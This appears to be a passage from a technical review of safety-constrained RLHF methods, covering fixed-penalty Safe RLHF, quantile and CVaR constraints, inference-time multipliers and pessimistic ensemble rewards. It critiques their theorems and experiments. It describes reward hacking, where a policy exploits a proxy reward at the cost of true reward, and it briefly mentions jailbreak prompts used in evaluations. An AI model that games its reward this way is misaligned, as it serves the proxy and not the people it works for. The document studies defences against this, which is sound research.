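Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, do without a learned multiplier. Apart from the usual KL term, they maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − λ max{ 0, E[ c(x, y) ] − d },

with λ fixed. For the delivery robot, this is 6 + 4p − λ max{0, 2p − 1}, and the best p is exactly ½ for *every* λ above 2. An ordinary fixed penalty cannot do this, because it continues to reward lower costs after the policy has met the budget. Designers only need a λ higher than the right price. If Fast earned 14 instead of 10, the right price would rise to 4, and λ = 10 would still give p = ½.

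Their theorem states that, if rewards lie between −R and R, the best policy under this penalty earns at least as much as the best permitted policy, and exceeds the limit by no more than ε if λ ≥ R/ε. The first part holds because the best permitted policy incurs no penalty. The second relies on the fact that λ times the violation cannot exceed the extra reward earned over the best permitted policy. Unless all rewards are positive, however, that extra reward can be as large as 2R, so λ should be twice as large as the theorem requires. The result also applies to an exact optimum, which PPO may not find. In practice, the researchers chose λ by trying several values. They acknowledge that the limit applies to the average and not to each reply.

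They also replaced the cost model with one trained on 2,500 labelled replies. Training on comparisons makes a model rank replies even when all of them are safe, and five replies yield ten comparisons but only five labels of "safe" or "unsafe". The comparisons can therefore push a safe reply into the unsafe range. In one example, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and the reply recommends calling a locksmith. The original cost model gave this reply an unsafe score of 0.80, while the new one gave it 0.05. Out of 1,000 replies from a Safe RLHF model, the original cost model classified 94 as safe and the new one classified 786 as safe. Human reviewers agreed that 714 of the 786 were safe, so about one in eleven was unsafe.

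The headline result is that the new method gave safe replies to 106 of 120 jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a model's safety training, while Safe RLHF gave 22. However, the new method's own cost model was used to classify the replies as safe or unsafe. The advantage was much smaller when people compared replies to 1,172 prompts. The new method won 59% of the comparisons on harmlessness and 54% on helpfulness, counting ties as half. The researchers changed both the cost model and the penalty, so these results do not show how much the penalty contributed.

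### Limits on the whole distribution of costs

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* compares the new policy's costs with those of the reference policy at every quantile. Let Q_π(q) be the cost that a share q of the policy's replies do not exceed. The method, RAD, requires

∫₀¹ w(q) max{ 0, Q_ref(q) − Q_π(q) } dq ≥ m,

where m is the required improvement and w(q) sets the importance of each quantile. Equal weights treat all quantiles alike, while a weight of 1/α on the worst share α, and zero elsewhere, corresponds to CVaR. The aim is stochastic dominance, in which the new policy's cost is no higher than the reference policy's at any quantile.

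The constraint is weaker than that, because it counts improvements and ignores quantiles where the new policy is *worse*. Suppose the reference policy is a corridor that costs 2 on every trip, and the new policy is the Fast route. Fast costs 2 less on 98% of trips, so the integral with equal weights is 1.96, even though the mean cost is the same and the other 2% of trips now cost 100. With CVaR weights at α = 0.05, the integral is still 1.2, although CVaR has risen from 2 to 40. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the risk measure falls by at least m if the new policy is not worse at any quantile with nonzero weight, and they say that training typically comes close to this condition. Otherwise, higher costs at some quantiles count against the improvements at others and may outweigh them.

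The experiment required an improvement of 10 and gave Safe RLHF a matching limit on average cost. The table shows results for four choices of w. The last column gives results on HarmBench, a separate set of adversarial prompts, with GPT-4o-mini judging which of two replies was less harmful.

| Training | Safe replies, by the cost model | Against Safe RLHF: win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 93% | |
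| RAD, CVaR weights | 97% | 29% / 47% / 25% |
| RAD, exponential weights | 96% | 28% / 52% / 20% |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38% / 22% / 40% |
| RAD, VaR weights | 88% | 40% / 29% / 32% |

The CVaR version had the highest number of safe replies and a lower tail cost than Safe RLHF, but a higher average cost and less helpful replies. The VaR version was the worst according to the cost model but won more often than it lost on HarmBench. The order is uncertain because each version had three training runs and win rates varied by up to 11 points.

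These results also provide little evidence about rare harms. Training sampled two replies per prompt, and a test of 1,000 replies has only about a 10% chance of including a harm that occurs once in 10,000. The difference between 93% and 97% concerns failures that are still common.

### A multiplier applied when the model answers

The same group then tried to impose a limit without retraining the model. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, start from the Safe RLHF problem. For a fixed λ, the best policy has the closed form given above with r − λc in place of r, so the dual function is

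g(λ) = E_x[ β log Σ_y π_ref(y | x) e^((r(x, y) − λ c(x, y))/β) ] + λd.

Its slope is d minus the expected cost of that best policy, and the cost never rises as λ increases. The search over all policies therefore reduces to a search for λ. The program samples several replies from the reference policy for each of a small set of prompts and scores them. It then raises λ if the estimated cost is above d and lowers it if the cost is below, halving the search interval each time. For the robot with β = 1, a budget of 1 and the cautious reference policy, this gives λ = 0.90, as before.

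The simplest way to use λ is best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N replies and returns the one with the highest r − λc. According to the paper, λ corresponds to the solution of the constrained problem for this method, but the program calculated λ for a different policy, and it is right for best-of-N only at particular values of N. At λ = 0.90, the robot's score is 8.2 for Fast and 6 for Slow, so best-of-N chooses Fast whenever it appears among the samples. The reference policy proposes Fast 10% of the time, so the robot takes Fast on 47% of trips with N = 6 and on 81% with N = 16, where the expected cost is 1.63 against a budget of 1.

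In the paper's experiments on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B, the calibrated multiplier fell close to the point where best-of-N met the limit. On 1,024 BeaverTails prompts, best-of-N scored highest with two published scoring models among the methods that leave the model unchanged, but Safe RLHF had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness. Methods that apply the multiplier at each token have no exact guarantee, because finding the right probability for the next token would require summing over every possible continuation of the reply.

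GPT-4o-mini's ratings hardly differed between best-of-N with no multiplier, the calibrated multiplier (0.6 for Llama) and a much larger one. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge, whose ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scoring models. A judge that merges the two qualities would indeed miss a trade-off between them, but that leaves the scoring models as the only evidence that safety improved.

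### Training on the worst replies

Chaudhary and colleagues apply CVaR to the reward itself, without a separate cost model. As in Greenberg and colleagues' method, training starts with the whole batch and gradually narrows to the fraction α with the lowest returns.

In the main test, GPT-2, a small model from 2019, completed film reviews and earned reward for positive sentiment. On the most negative prompts, the average score was −2.61 for the original model, −1.16 after ordinary RLHF and −0.44 after training on the worst replies. With GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, the score rose from −1.51 to −1.11 in a single training run. The method also reduced toxicity on the hardest prompts in two other data sets.

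A high score did not always mean a good reply. One prompt called a film awful and its plot stupid, then ended with "The acting". The model continued "was fantastic and I loved", which raised the sentiment score from −2.99 to +0.69, but the resulting review made no sense.

The "tail" in these tests consists of the worst prompts. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead defines it as the worst replies to each prompt. Suppose one model always answers 5 prompts in 100 badly, and another answers every prompt badly one time in 20. Across all replies, both have a 5% failure rate and the same CVaR at α = 0.05. If we calculate CVaR for each prompt and then average, the first model fails on 5% of prompts and the second on all of them. The pooled measure suits a developer who counts incidents, while the per-prompt average suits one who wants every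 user to be able to rely on the answer.

Liu and colleagues train a single model that takes α as an input, so users can choose how cautious it should be. Training uses the formula of Rockafellar and Uryasev, reversed to apply to rewards instead of losses, and a second network predicts its threshold ν from the prompt and α. The value of α also determines how the model mixes five sets of additional weights, which enlarge it by about 1%. The main experiments used Pythia-70M, which has only 70 million parameters. The researchers trained it at α = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and tested it at levels in between. The table gives the average score of the worst fraction α of replies, where higher is better.

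| Model | Avoiding harm, α = 0.2 | Avoiding harm, α = 0.8 | Film reviews, α = 0.2 | Film reviews, α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −2.83 | −2.38 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Trained for α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Trained for α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Adjustable | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Separate model for each α | 8.58 | 9.21 | 0.68 | 0.91 |

The adjustable model nearly matches separate models trained for each level. On the harm task, however, so does the model trained for α = 0.1, even at α = 0.8, so users would lose almost nothing by always choosing caution. The adjustment helps more with film reviews, though those scores vary by about 0.2 between runs. The harm scores don't measure helpfulness, which caution is most likely to reduce. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that learned reward and cost models are imperfect substitutes for human judgement.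 As a check, they used another language model to compare replies, and at α = 0.2 on the harm task it chose the separately trained model 56% of the time.

### A pessimistic reward

Hahami and colleagues treat the score of a reply as uncertain, with a distribution p. This could come from an ensemble, which is a group of reward models trained separately. An adversary may replace p by another distribution Q, but pays β for each unit of KL divergence. The effective reward is what remains in the worst case:

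r̃ = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β KL(Q ‖ p) }.

This is the minimisation from the KL ball with β in place of θ, so the worst distribution again multiplies each probability by an exponential factor, here e^(−r/β), and rescales. Substituting it into the objective gives

r̃ = −β log E_p[ e^(−r/β) ].

For a large β this is close to the mean score, and for a small β it approaches the lowest score. If p is normal with mean μ and variance σ², it is exactly μ − σ²/(2β). Coste and colleagues had already tried three rules for combining an ensemble: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. In terms of the formula, the first rule assumes a large β, the second a small β, and the third a normal p. Hahami and colleagues use the same β here as for the policy's KL penalty, but note that the two could differ, since one limits the policy and the other limits the adversary.

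Suppose that eight of ten reward models give a reply 10 points and the other two give it 0:

| β | Exact formula | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.05 | 7.11 |
| 1 | 1.61 | −0.89 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | −80.9 |

At β = 1, the approximation is already below the lowest score from any of the models. The paper points out this problem but still recommends the approximation for small ensembles, because a few models provide too little information about the shape of the distribution. With five models, even the estimated variance has a typical error of 71%. But the approximation is least accurate when the models split into two groups, which is just the kind of disagreement an ensemble should reveal. The paper's argument is theoretical, and its main text reports no experiments.

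### Whether pessimism can replace the KL penalty

In 2025 Xu and colleagues (not the team behind TCRL) fine-tuned the reward model to be pessimistic and claimed that training then needs no KL penalty. Letting β go to 0 in the formula for r̃ helps to test this claim. The penalty on the policy disappears, and the effective reward becomes the lowest score in the ensemble. The policy then gives the reply whose lowest score is highest, which is safe as long as at least one reward model gives each bad reply a low score.

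If each of five reward models overrates one bad reply in ten and their errors are independent, all five overrate only one bad reply in 100,000. But the number of possible replies is enormous, and optimisation favours the ones that all five overrate, as it favours errors in a risk estimator. Shared errors make such replies more common, and Hahami and colleagues cite Eisenstein and colleagues' finding that ensembles can share failure modes. A strong enough KL penalty would keep an overrated reply rare if the reference policy seldom gives it, even when every reward model is wrong.

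The claim is therefore true only if the reward model is pessimistic about every bad reply the policy could learn to give, and a good result on one data set does not establish this. Pessimism does add protection against faults that the reference policy already has, where the KL penalty is weak, provided the reward models disagree about those faults.

### Regularising states or actions

The KL penalty in RLHF compares the probabilities of actions. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue for comparing occupancy measures, which also include the states a policy reaches. They call a learned or hand-written reward a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions a base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy leaves the true reward lower than under the base policy. In a traffic simulation, for example, average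 speed is a good proxy for short journeys while people drive normally, but the correlation breaks down when an algorithm optimises speed.

They prove that staying close to the base policy gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. A bound of this kind takes only a few steps. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the base policy, and let k be their correlation. The proxy then equals k times the true reward plus an error, which has mean 0 and variance 1 − k² under the base policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a new policy can change the average error by at most √((1 − k²) χ²), where

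χ² = Σ_{s,a} x_π(s, a)² / x_base(s, a) − 1

and x is the occupancy measure, scaled to sum to 1. Therefore

gain in true reward ≥ (1/k) [ gain in proxy − √((1 − k²) χ²) ].

With k = 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1, the true reward rises by at least 0.5 if χ² is 1. If χ² is 4, the bound does not guarantee any gain. With a better proxy, the policy can move further before the guarantee is lost.

The χ² divergence is more sensitive than KL to rare behaviour. If the base policy takes an action once in 10,000 times and the new policy takes it once in 100, the KL divergence is only 0.04, but the χ² divergence is 0.98. Occupancy matters when one choice has lasting effects. Suppose a robot almost always turns right at the first junction of a 100-step task, and the new policy turns left but otherwise acts the same. The action probabilities differ at only one step, but the robot spends nearly the whole task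 in places it rarely visited before.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested occupancy regularisation on traffic control, a pandemic simulation, blood glucose control and RLHF. They report that it led to better true reward in all four, and that in some environments it was hard to find an action-penalty weight that prevented hacking and still allowed improvement. The method needs another learned network to estimate the divergence, so its protection depends on the accuracy of that estimate.

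For a single reply, the choice between states and actions matters little, because RLHF adds up the penalty over all tokens and so already compares complete texts. It matters more for an agent that runs programs, since two commands that differ by one character can leave a computer in very different states. The experiments with Safe RLHF and its successors covered only single replies, not such agents, and the largest model trained or steered had 8 billion parameters.
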